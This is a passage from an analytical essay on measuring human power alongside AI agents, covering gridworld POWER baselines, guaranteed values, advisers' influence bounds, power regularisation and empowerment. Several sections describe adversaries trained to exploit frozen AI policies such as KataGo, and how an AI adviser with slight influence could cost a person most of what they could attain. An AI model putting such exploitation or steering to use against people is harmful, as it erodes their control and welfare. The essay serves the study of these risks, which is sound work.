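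We need a baseline to calculate H's retained value, but Harris's POWER figures for a lone agent on the same grids are unsuitable because they measure something different. The lone agent has one reward for each cell, nine in all on the small grid, and it can walk to its best cell and stay there. H has 81 rewards, one for each pair of positions, and it loses a good pair whenever A moves. In the single-turn calculation, a lone agent with two moves has a POWER of 0.67, while H has only 0.62 next to an A with two moves, even if A moves at random. Comparing these figures would therefore attribute to A's optimisation a loss it did not cause.

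A better baseline is H's POWER while A is still moving at random, with the same joint states and rewards. The first step of the procedure already finds the policies that maximise this quantity, so most of the computation is done. In the single-turn calculation, H's retained value on this baseline is 100 per cent in every row, even though the two agents' POWERs move in opposite directions from row to row. This is strong evidence against treating misalignment by default as a measure of disempowerment.

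Over longer horizons, and especially with blocking, H's retained value is probably below 100 per cent, but the posts compare states with one another and not with this baseline. Readers could calculate the value using POWERplay, the code released by Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. The release includes commands that reproduce every figure in the series and examples of finished results, and users can define their own worlds and policies. Gladstone AI hopes that a graduate student with some programming experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

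What A does while H is learning affects more than the baseline. Harris and simonsdsuo call this behaviour A's seed policy, and in all the published two-agent experiments it is random movement. In their unpublished early tests, the choice of seed policy affected the results fairly strongly. When A followed a fixed pattern in the first step, H tended to end up easier to exploit than when A moved at random. This makes sense, because an H that has seen only one pattern has had no incentive to prepare for others.

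The effect can be large, as the example of two drivers meeting on a narrow road shows. Suppose H learned to drive straight on because it trained on an empty road, where that is best. A's best response is to swerve, and H gets 1. If H instead learned while A swerved at random half the time, driving on gave H 1 when A swerved and −2 when they crashed, for an average of −1/2. Swerving averaged 1/4, so H learned to swerve. A responds by driving on, and H gets 0.

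Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one H's fixed policy leads to depends on what A happened to be doing while H learned. The example also shows that a fixed policy can help H. An H that will drive on whatever happens has in effect made a commitment, and a fast-learning A will quickly learn to give way.

### What H loses by not adapting

In the three-room example, suppose A wants one room for itself and closes the door to it. A's choice doesn't depend on H's ranking, so each of the three rooms is equally likely to be closed. If H learned alone, it has only seen open doors, so it walks to its favourite room. H gets nothing if that door is closed, which happens one time in three, so on average it keeps 2/3 of the value of 1 it had without A.

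An H that adapts goes to its second-best room, worth 1/2, when its favourite is closed, so it keeps 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. The frozen H loses 1/3. Half of that loss, 1/6, comes from A closing a room, and H could not recover it by changing its behaviour. The other 1/6 comes from H's failure to adapt. The difference between the adaptive and the frozen H is larger if A knows H's ranking and always closes the favourite.

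| What H does | A closes a room it wants for itself | A always closes H's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to its favourite regardless | 2/3 | 0 |
| Takes the best room still open | 5/6 | 1/2 |

If we measured power with H's behaviour fixed, we would conclude that A had taken everything in the right-hand column, even though H could still have had half.

However, Harris and simonsdsuo's procedure would not give the figures in the first row, because their H learns with A present and acting at random. In the three rooms, this H would have met closed doors during training and learned to take the best room still open. Its actions can depend on what it sees even though its policy is fixed, so with the doors visible it would score 5/6 and 1/2, the same as an H that adapts.

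Freezing hurts this better-trained H only when it has to act before it can see what A has done. Suppose H must commit to a room first, and a door closes while it is on its way. During training every door was equally likely to close, so H learned to set out for its favourite room. Against an A that wants a room for itself, H gets 2/3. If H could find out which room A wants, it would avoid that room and get 5/6. If H knows only that A wants one of the three, it can't improve on 2/3, so freezing does it no harm. H's loss from being frozen therefore depends on how much it could have learned about A's plans. On the grids both agents move at the same time, so H always chooses before it sees A's move.

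H's POWER in this sense is a lower limit on what H could attain against A's current policy, but not on what H would get if both kept adapting. If H changes its policy, A may change too, and H could end up worse off than before, as a driver in a game of chicken could after giving up a commitment to drive on.

### Fixed players in simulated sports and Go

Machine-learning researchers have also studied fixed policies, but to find out how reliably trained systems perform. Their experiments measure how much a fixed policy loses when an opponent optimises against it. The opponent is hostile by design, since one side's win is the other's loss, so the measured losses are weak evidence about an A with an unrelated goal.

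In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) worked with simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. They stopped training one robot, the victim, and trained an adversary to beat it. They consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

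In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The runner won 53 per cent of games against an ordinary blocker, but only 14 per cent against the adversary, which never stood up and had less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner. With the ordinary blocker as the baseline, the runner therefore kept about a quarter of its value. Against a blocker that moved at random, the runner lost less than 1 per cent of games. With that baseline, which is closer to the one in the gridworlds, it kept only about a seventh.

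Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary's position from the runner and changed nothing else. The runner now won 99 per cent of the games against the same adversary. It had been physically able to win almost every time, but had lost because its fixed policy reacted badly to what it saw. A frozen policy's score can therefore fall far below what the agent could attain. Against the ordinary blocker, however, hiding the opponent's position raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent.

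The adversaries did less well in some settings. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the match at once, they won 62 and 45 per cent of matches against two of the three victims, less than ordinary opponents did. They also did poorly against four-legged robots with simpler bodies.

After retraining, the runner lost only about 10 per cent of its games to the original adversary. But when the researchers froze it again and trained new adversaries, these won at least as often as the original had before the retraining. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. One retrained against both did better, but still lost to the ordinary blocker 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent before retraining.

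Even very strong players can have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo ran at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

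The adversary was a bad Go player that even amateurs beat, and it did well against KataGo only because it had learned from KataGo's own play. The gridworld procedure likewise lets A learn after H has stopped. This advantage can let a fairly weak agent beat a much stronger one, so A is not necessarily the more capable agent.

It also matters which side's behaviour is fixed. Harris and simonsdsuo assume that the human's is, because an AI would learn faster. In these experiments the AI system is fixed, as it is whenever a company deploys a model and stops training it. Wang and colleagues report that human experts could copy the adversary's approach and consistently beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. The assumption of a fixed human therefore suits a fixed AI less well than one that keeps learning from the people around it.

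These results reflect a fixed policy's exploitability, which is how much more a best response gets against that policy than it would get against perfect play. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, because finding the true best response would take far too long. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on it. The 28 per cent of games that KataGo still won at ten million positions a move is therefore an upper limit on the share its fixed policy would win against the best possible opponent.

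Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness in three ways. In the first, they trained KataGo on positions like those in which it had lost, and it then never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further against the improved program, using 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won 92 per cent of games.

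The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. KataGo soon beat each adversary it trained against more than 95 per cent of the time. But the last adversary won 90 per cent of its games against the final version of KataGo. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent after training with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power.

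For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but it was vulnerable to the same class of attack. They concluded that none of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries.

Nine rounds of adapting made KataGo harder to beat. When it examined 65,536 positions before each move, the last adversary's win rate dropped to 42 per cent. Adapting to past opponents therefore seems to help H somewhat, but the benefit shrinks sharply if A can adapt again after H.

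*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter against a set of frozen policies until the exploiter stopped improving. Policies that had learned by playing against other learners were generally harder to exploit than one that had learned in a single-player setting, but the exploiter still ended up winning more than half its games against every one of them.

Ordinary matches don't reveal this kind of weakness. In experiments with the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The gap comes from one training run for each defence, so its exact size is uncertain. The result still suggests that H's record against its usual opponents is a poor guide to how much power H would keep against an A that optimises against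 it.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles the three rooms. An adversary removes some of the moves open to an agent that learned by playing against itself, mostly in small versions of poker. Removing moves chosen by the adversary did more damage than removing moves at random. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover when they trained for longer. This may be because most of the harm came from losing the moves themselves, like the 1/6 that even an adapting H loses when A takes a room, or because the training methods were bad at finding whatever good replies remained.

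Most of these games are zero-sum, so an adversary that maximises its own reward behaves the same as one that minimises the victim's. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) compares these two kinds of adversary in a game where both players can gain. An adversary free to ruin the game collected no coins, and every victim scored zero. These scores don't measure the quality of the victims' policies, because the victims could not affect their own reward. Adversaries that had to play sensibly for some reward of their own still found weaknesses in fixed victims, and training against them made victims more robust.

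## What an agent can guarantee whatever the other does

KataGo kept losing because each new adversary could study a policy that had stopped changing. A player who expects this can instead look for a policy that holds up against every opponent. In symbols, H's guaranteed value is the best of its worst results:

W_R(s) = max over π_H of min over π_A of V_R(s | π_H, π_A)

Here V_R(s | π_H, π_A) is the total discounted reward that H expects from state s, under goal R, when the agents follow policies π_H and π_A. The calculation assumes that A's reward is always the negative of H's, which makes the game zero-sum. If H follows the policy that achieves the maximum, it can expect at least W_R(s) even if the real A wants something else.

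### Shapley's stochastic games

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) supplies the mathematics. It extended the theory of zero-sum games from single encounters to worlds that change in response to both players. Its games have the structure of Littman's Markov games, and on each turn both players see the current state and then act simultaneously.

Shapley proved that if there are finitely many states and actions and the players discount future rewards, the most H can guarantee itself equals the lowest level to which A can hold it. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, restate the theorem and add that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. So H does no worse by announcing its policy before A does, as long as both may randomise. If they can't randomise, announcing first can hurt H. In matching pennies, for example, a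 matcher who announces "heads" loses every round, while one who announces a fair coin flip breaks even on average.

We can calculate the guaranteed value state by state:

W_R(s) = val [ R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · W_R(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. For every pair of actions, the bracket gives H's present reward plus what H can guarantee from the next turn on. These numbers form the table of a one-turn zero-sum game, and val is the value of that game. One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for W_R, solving the one-turn game in each state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. Each round shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. If A has only one action, val is an ordinary maximum and W_R is the V*_R of a lone agent.

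*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) solves a small game that we can describe as H hiding while A watches the exit. On each turn H either waits or runs, and A either waits or pounces. If both wait, H gets nothing on that turn and they face the same choice again. If only one waits, H escapes and receives 1 on that turn and every later one. If H runs as A pounces, A catches H, who gets nothing from then on.

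An H that never runs gets nothing, because A can wait forever. An H that always runs on the fifth turn also gets nothing, because A can pounce on the fifth turn. H has to run at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed value is

v = 1 / (1 + √(1 − γ))

and H achieves it by running with probability 1 − v on each turn. If only the present turn counts, v is 1/2. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.76, and at γ = 0.99 it is 0.91, with H running on about one turn in eleven. A may know these probabilities exactly without reducing H's guarantee, but A must not learn in advance how the coin will land.

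Guaranteed value is harder to compute than a lone agent's value. Attia and Oliu-Barton call it a famous open problem whether a computer can find the value of a finite stochastic game in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. The games in this section are small enough to solve by hand.

### What A knows about H's goals

In the three-room example, an A that knows H's ranking does the most damage by closing the door to H's favourite. This leaves H with 1/2, or with 0 if H is frozen and still walks to its favourite.

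If A has to close a door without knowing the ranking, it cannot deliberately choose the one that would harm H most. H then keeps 5/6 on average, the same as when A closed a room it wanted for itself, even though A still wants to harm H as much as possible.

We calculate the figure for the informed A by finding the worst door for each ranking and then averaging over the rankings. For the uninformed A, we first average over the rankings for each door and then find the worst door. The first figure can never be higher than the second, because an informed A could always ignore what it knows.

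H's guarantee depends on what A knows about H's goal and, separately, on what A knows about H's next move. The table gives H's guaranteed average value in each case.

| Order of moves | A knows H's ranking | A does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| H sees the doors before it chooses | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| H and A choose at the same moment | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A sees which room H has committed to | 0 | 0 |

When H and an informed A choose at the same moment, H has to be unpredictable, which reduces its payoff. Its best policy is to go to the favourite room one time in three and to the second-best room the rest of the time. In the bottom row, A does not need to know the ranking because it can close the door H is heading for.

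Partial knowledge gives results in between. Suppose H sees the doors first, and A's best guess at H's favourite is right with probability q. A closes the door it guessed, and H keeps 1 − q/2. With no information, q is 1/3 and H keeps 5/6. If A has learned only which room H likes least, q is 1/2 and H keeps 3/4.

A can also learn H's ranking by watching H choose. Suppose they play on two days, H's ranking stays the same, and A doesn't know it at first. H takes the best open room on the first day and keeps 5/6. The room H chose is H's favourite with probability 2/3, so A closes it on the second day, and H keeps only 2/3. H could conceal its ranking by choosing between the open rooms at random on the first day, but it would lose 1/3 that day and gain only 1/6 on the second.

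Secrecy protects H against a hostile A, but it also stops a well-meaning A from helping. In the traveller's tree, knowing H's goal let a helpful ferry pilot raise H's POWER at the landing by 1/6 and a hostile one lower it by the same amount. Telling the pilot the goal therefore raises H's POWER on average only if the pilot is more likely to help than to harm. A guaranteed value thus depends partly on what A knows about H's goal.

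### One number for each goal

Oberman defines the power of a human with an AI adviser as a guaranteed value. He writes u for the human's utility function, which plays the part of the reward function, and x for the state:

W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x, ε | π, σ)

The human picks the policy π and the adviser picks the messages σ. On each turn, the human does what the message recommends with probability ε, the adviser's influence. Otherwise the human carries out their own plan, which does not depend on the messages. Oberman holds ε constant while calculating the guarantee.

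He defines the human's power as the whole collection of values W_u, one for each possible utility function, rather than averaging them over goals. In the three-room example, someone with the usual ranking can guarantee 1/2. Someone who finds every room worth 1 can guarantee 1, because closing a door does not make them worse off. Someone who would accept only one particular room can guarantee 0. Comparing whole collections leaves many positions unranked, such as the village and the landing.

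Oberman doesn't average over goals, partly because a human has only one set of preferences. He also wants to avoid the step that critics such as Thorstad attack in the theorems about power-seeking, where much depends on which goals one counts and how heavily one weights them. Without averaging, Oberman can't claim that most goals lead an AI to seek power, but he considers this acceptable because his argument needs only a single goal for the adviser.

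He also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. An agent that receives high rewards whatever it does has high POWER, although it controls nothing. This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to any single W_u. The prisoner who wants only to stay in his cell has the highest possible guaranteed value for that goal. His lack of control shows up only in the rest of the collection, for example in the low value for the goal of going outside. When Oberman measures losses, he uses only the value for the person's actual utility function, so locking the door on a contented prisoner counts as no loss.

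Oberman takes the minimum separately for each utility function, so the imaginary adviser can tailor its messages to the person's goal. Averaging his values over the six rankings of the rooms would give 1/2, not 5/6. Assuming that the adviser knows the goal may be sensible for an AI that talks with someone every day, since people tell an adviser a good deal about what they want. But it understates H's power when the AI never observes the human's goal, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model.

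### More influence, lower guarantees

Oberman proves that a human's guaranteed value never rises as the adviser's influence grows, whatever the human's goal, because an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. If influence rises from 10 to 30 per cent, for example, the adviser can use the extra 20 points to recommend whatever the human was going to do anyway, which leaves the human as well off as before. So the adviser can still do all the harm it could do at 10 per cent, and may be able to do more.

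The theorem requires an assumption that Oberman calls Echo. For every action the human could take, the adviser must have some message, or random mixture of messages, that recommends the action and leads to the same consequences. Oberman considers this realistic for a language model, which can produce any text up to some length. The assumption excludes some useful devices that cannot give bad advice, such as a navigation system that can only display the fastest route. A driver who would not find that route alone can guarantee a quicker journey by following the system more often, so the guarantee rises with the system's influence.

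The model also leaves out a common way of using advice, which is to draw inferences from it. Oberman's human either obeys a message or ignores it, whereas a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. He notes that a human who could also reason from the messages could guarantee at least as much, so his figures may overstate what such a person loses.

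To track losses over time, Oberman compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can attain at turn t. Write V(x) for what the person could attain alone from state x. The average loss is

Loss = E[V(x₀) − V(x_t)] + E[V(x_t) − W(x_t, ε_t)] − E[credit]

The first part, displacement, is the loss the person has already suffered by ending up in a worse state. The second part, which Oberman calls the channel term, is the drop in what they can guarantee from that state because they now follow the adviser some of the time. The credit is how much more than the guarantee the actual adviser allows the person to attain.

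For example, suppose a person could have attained 10 on their own, but the adviser recommended moving to a town with fewer jobs, where they could attain only 7 alone. They now follow the adviser so often that they can guarantee only 5, but its actual advice is decent, so they can expect 6.5. Displacement is 10 − 7 = 3, the channel term is 7 − 5 = 2 and the credit is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, so the total loss is 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5.

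The guarantee cancels out of this total because it lowers the second part and raises the credit by the same amount. That leaves 10 − 6.5, the starting value minus the person's prospects with the actual adviser. For someone who thinks that depending on an adviser is itself a loss of power, the channel term is therefore a better measure than the total.

### Small influence and large losses

Oberman also bounds how much a given influence can cost. Suppose that two versions of a process start in the same state, and that on each turn their probabilities for what happens next differ by at most κ. More exactly, no event's probability differs by more than κ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the two versions then differ by at most

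κ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single diversion can make the person lose everything from that turn on, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). The other appears because a diversion can happen on any turn, and the discounted sum of these chances is κ/(1 − γ). An adviser with influence ε changes each turn's probabilities by at most ε, so a person who keeps to their own best plan loses at most ε/(1 − γ)².

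In Oberman's example, γ is 0.9 and the influence κ is 0.05, which gives a bound of 5, half of the maximum value of 10. At γ = 0.99, an influence of 0.01 gives a bound of 100, which is the whole attainable value. So a limit on influence per turn does not rule out total loss for an agent with a long horizon. The bound is informative only if κ is below 1 − γ.

An upper bound doesn't show that such losses occur, but we can calculate the actual worst cases in two of Oberman's examples. In the first, the person chooses each turn between a valuable task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and a bad choice affects only that turn. In the second, a single diversion moves the person permanently into a state worth 0. The figures are for γ = 0.99 and an influence of 0.01.

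| Effect of following bad advice once | Greatest loss out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Costs the reward of that turn | 1 |
| Costs the reward of every later turn | about 50 |

The difference comes entirely from whether the person can recover. Even in the second case they keep about half of their value, because they will probably avoid the trap for some time and the early turns count most. They lose much more if the reward comes late. Suppose the person is working on a project that has value only if finished, which takes 500 turns, and one bad step ruins it. Their chance of finishing is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. An adviser whom they follow one time in a hundred can therefore destroy more than 99 per cent of what they could attain alone. So the warning is sound for people with distant goals and fragile plans, but it exaggerates the danger for someone whose mistakes are easy to correct.

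### What a partner could take away

Guaranteed value assumes that A is hostile from beginning to end. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a milder test. They ask how much a partner could cost an agent by acting against it for one turn and then returning to normal:

power of A over H = (H's expected reward if both keep to their policies) − (H's expected reward if A now makes the move that is worst for H)

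This quantity is called one-step adversarial power. It measures A's power over H, so a high value is bad for H. If A leaves all three doors open, its one-step power over H is still 1/2, because it could have closed H's favourite.

The measure is relative to A's usual behaviour. If each of A's possible actions takes 10 points from H, A has no power over H in this sense, since A could not have made things worse. The measure can also miss threats that take more than one turn. Suppose A can lock H in by turning two keys on successive turns, and A's usual policy never turns either. A single hostile turn does no harm because A then goes back to its usual policy, so A's one-step power is zero. H's guaranteed value, however, allows for A turning both keys.

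Li and Dennis use the measure to train agents that avoid depending on their partners. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the partner's power over it, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. They illustrate this with the Attack-Defense game. The table shows one player's reward.

| Player's move | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
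| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two players who care only about reward both play X and get 3 each. But if one player's partner switched to Z, that player's reward would fall from 3 to 0, so with weight λ on this possible loss, X scores 3 − 3λ. Y scores 2 for any λ, because the partner can't affect its reward. The player therefore prefers Y when 3 − 3λ < 2, or λ > 1/3.

In a one-turn game like this one, λ works like the probability that the partner turns hostile, since a reward of 3 with probability 1 − λ and 0 with probability λ also has an expected value of 3 − 3λ. At λ = 0 the player trusts the partner completely, and at λ = 1 it chooses the move with the highest guaranteed reward, which here is Y, with 2. A larger version of the game has five useful moves, which give rewards of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 in normal play and −2, 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 under attack. The player should switch from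 the first move to the second at λ = 0.2, to the third at 0.4, and to the fourth at 2/3. Li and Dennis's training methods found the best moves at the weights they tried between 0 and 1.

Li and Dennis also prove that every finite game has a set of policies in which each agent makes this trade-off as well as it can, given what the others do. Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, doesn't apply directly, because here an agent's score depends on the policies themselves and not only on the moves. They therefore construct a related game in which an adversary sometimes, by chance, chooses a partner's move. They apply the penalty in every state, including those that agents reach only after a partner has misbehaved, because otherwise one betrayal would remove the incentive to guard against another.

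Li and Dennis ran their larger experiments in a cooking game for two cooks. The cooks make nine soups in a session if one uses a shared pot and the other uses a private pot further away. If both use their private pots, they make eight, but neither can spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Li and Dennis compared training for reward alone with two ways of limiting power at λ = 0.25. One subtracts the penalty on every turn, and the other occasionally replaces the partner's move with a hostile one during training.

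| Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Penalty on every turn | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| Occasional hostile moves | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |

The power figures can exceed the reward because they add up what the partner could have taken on each turn. The penalty reduced the cooks' reward by 10 per cent and their exposure to each other by about 60 per cent. These are averages over five runs, and the power figures varied a good deal between runs.

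In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that lost the cooks 100,000 points, and λ was 0.0001. Cooks trained for reward alone earned 104.7, but the power over them averaged about 140,000 for one cook and 242,000 for the other. The penalty reduced these averages to 138 and 132 and lowered the reward by about ten points. Cooks trained with occasional hostile moves earned 105.0 but remained exposed to losses of about 297,000 and 78,000, presumably because a hostile move on one turn in ten thousand was too rare to learn from. When Li and Dennis used a cruder adversary that always tried to interfere, power fell to about 200, but the reward also dropped, to 65.5.

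The experiments show that agents can learn to depend less on each other, with a modest loss in performance, when the environment includes a safer way to do the job. Li and Dennis provided one by giving each cook a private pot. They tested only cooks who shared the same reward, so we can't tell from the results how the method would work for an H facing an A with a different goal.

*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the measure to messages. It compares an agent's expected reward after the message it received with its expected reward after the most damaging message its partner could have sent. Unlike Oberman's human, this agent interprets the message and then follows its own policy, so a partner can harm it by recommending a bad action or by misleading it about the state of the world.

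### Is it power if someone else allows it?

Suppose A could close H's favourite door but leaves it open. A has one-step power over H but does H no harm. Political philosophers have long asked whether H has lost power in such a case. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. He called this domination. Oberman explicitly adopts the idea, and the minimum in his formula is meant to measure it.

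The best argument for Pettit's view is the case of a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes every day of his life, but only as long as the master stays kind. He therefore has reason to flatter the master and to avoid requests that might annoy him, and he can't rely on any plan the master might come to dislike. Two people with identical lives can differ in how much they depend on someone else's goodwill, and a measure based only on what they get won't reflect the difference.

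A close parallel to Oberman's example with the valuable task is an adviser that always recommends what the person was going to do. The person loses nothing and gets 1 on every turn. But if they follow the advice 90 per cent of the time, they can guarantee only 0.1. The low guarantee matters because an AI's behaviour can change after people have come to depend on it. Its developer may update it, someone may attack it, or it may fail in a situation nobody tested. Li and Dennis argue that limiting a partner's power protects against failures, attacks and changes of incentive without anyone having to predict which will occur.

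Brian Barry supported a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 1980 essay on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He distinguished luck, which is a person's chance of getting what they want without trying, from what their own efforts add to that chance. Someone whose wishes happen to match those of the people in charge may always get what they want and still have little power. Barry thought power must include the ability to get one's way against resistance.

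For the three rooms, we can define luck as the average value H would get by entering an open room at random. The rest of H's value comes from being able to choose.

| What A does | H's value | Luck | Added by H's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all doors open | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Closes H's favourite | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Closes the room H likes least | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, A has done H no harm, and H still gets its favourite room. But H's own choice now adds only half as much as before, the same as when A closes the favourite. Comparing H's value with and without A would show no change. Barry's distinction also shows a limit of guaranteed value, which includes any luck that A cannot take away. This is why the contented prisoner scores so highly.

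However, a worst case that A will never choose may be a poor guide to how H's life will go. An airline passenger's guaranteed value is close to zero during the flight, since the pilots could crash the plane. Passengers are right to board anyway, because they have good evidence about how pilots behave. Someone who refused to depend on others in this way would also give up surgery, most jobs and most friendships. In the Attack-Defense game, a player who insists on the guarantee gets 2 in every round instead of a possible 3, which is a mistake if the partner attacks less than a third of the time.

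If A is capable enough to ruin H from every position, H's guaranteed value is equally low everywhere. It then can't distinguish a free person from a captive, or an A that respects people from one that exploits them. Guaranteed value would therefore be least informative when A is very capable, which is the case that most worries AI safety researchers.

A defender of Pettit can reply that this result is correct, because people who live alongside such an A would have only the freedom it allowed them. That seems to describe their dependence correctly, but when the guarantee is zero in every case, it doesn't help anyone choose between two policies for A or two situations for H. Those choices require an estimate of what A will do, and the airline passenger has far better evidence about pilots than anyone has about a future A more capable than H.

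One compromise is to take the minimum only over the policies that A might realistically follow. In the three-room example, excluding every policy that depends on H's ranking raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 5/6. Each exclusion then needs a justification. A reliable barrier that keeps A from learning the ranking would be a good reason, because it would still hold if A turned hostile. A record of good behaviour is a weaker reason, because an A that plans to turn on H later may behave well until then.

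## How far an agent's own actions still shape the future

The measures so far all start from a goal, or a set of goals, that H might have. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one that needs no goals. They noticed that sugar near a bacterium, high rank for a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that whoever has more moves available tends to do better. But several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. So instead of counting actions, Klyubin and colleagues measure how far an agent's choice of action determines what the agent later observes, which they call empowerment.

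### Mutual information and empowerment

Take the door that A sometimes holds shut. H either pushes it or leaves it alone, with equal probability, and an observer sees only whether the door is open afterwards. If every push opens the door, the observer learns which of the two equally likely actions H took, so the mutual information between H's action and the state of the door is 1 bit.

If A holds the door shut against three pushes out of four, an open door still proves that H pushed, but the observer sees an open door only one time in eight. A closed door leaves the odds of a push at 3 to 4, so the observer is almost as uncertain as before. On average, the observer now learns only 0.14 bits. If A alone decided whether the door opened, the mutual information would be zero.

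In general, for H's actions a and later states s′,

I = Σ p(a) · p(s′ | a) · log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of an action and a state. The fraction compares how likely s′ is after action a with how likely it is overall. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. When A is present, p(s′ | a) is the probability P_A from the first section, which accounts for A's policy.

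The result depends on how often H takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value H could reach by choosing these frequencies. With A at the door, H reaches this maximum by pushing about 38 per cent of the time, which raises the figure only from 0.138 to 0.145 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), by Jung, Polani and Stone, describes an agent for which the choice matters much more. It has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, it takes the remaining action only 1 per cent of the time, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could take that action half the time.

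Over a horizon of n steps, a stands for a sequence of n actions and s′ for what H senses n steps later. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon might notice it. So A could lower H's empowerment by hiding the results of H's actions from H, without changing those results.

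H can also be wrong about its own influence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world actually responds to the agent, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the agent believes the world responds. If A has locked one of the three doors without H knowing, H may have lost objective empowerment while its subjective empowerment is unchanged.

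Empowerment describes what H could do. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the mix of actions that gives the maximum is not the agent's actual behaviour. Effective empowerment uses the actual behaviour instead, and it can be very different. Suppose H has one fixed ranking of the rooms and always walks to its favourite. An observer who knows this learns nothing from seeing where H ends up, so H's effective empowerment is zero even with all three doors open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that an agent which pursues a known goal without randomness generates no information of this kind. They see maximising the information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities, because the first requires randomness and the second tends to avoid it.

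### Influence without goals

In the three-room example, H can bring about three outcomes while all the doors are open, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If A closes any one door, H has two outcomes left and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. H's value, however, drops to 1/2 if A closes the door to H's favourite room and stays at 1 if A closes the door to the room H likes least.

This is not simply an error, because empowerment measures how much depends on H's choice, and closing either door reduces that. Barry's distinction between luck and choice gave a similar result, since H's own choice added 1/4 in both cases. But empowerment doesn't show whether A has taken away anything H wanted.

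POWER and empowerment also differ at the ferry in the traveller's tree. Suppose the pilot knows H's goal and sails to the island H prefers without being asked. H's POWER at the landing is then 2/3, as high as any pilot can make it, but its empowerment is zero, because nothing H does affects the destination. If the pilot takes orders instead, H has 1 bit of empowerment. H also has 1 bit if the pilot always sails to the island H didn't name, because H can reach either island by naming the other. This is true even if H hasn't worked out what the pilot does and so ends up on the wrong island every time.

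An assistant that maximises someone's empowerment can serve them badly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person has four possible goals, three turns and a robot that decides which controls work. In one setting, the person can flip one of seven switches on each turn, or none, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals. This gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other setting, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the goals on any of the three turns. Including the history in which the person reaches no goal, that makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the first setting, where the person can't reach any goal.

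Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that an AI model carried out their derivations, but anyone can check this result by counting. The result also holds if we count only the possible states after the third turn, instead of whole histories as they do. The switches then give 64 states, or 6 bits, and the goals give 5, or 2.3 bits.

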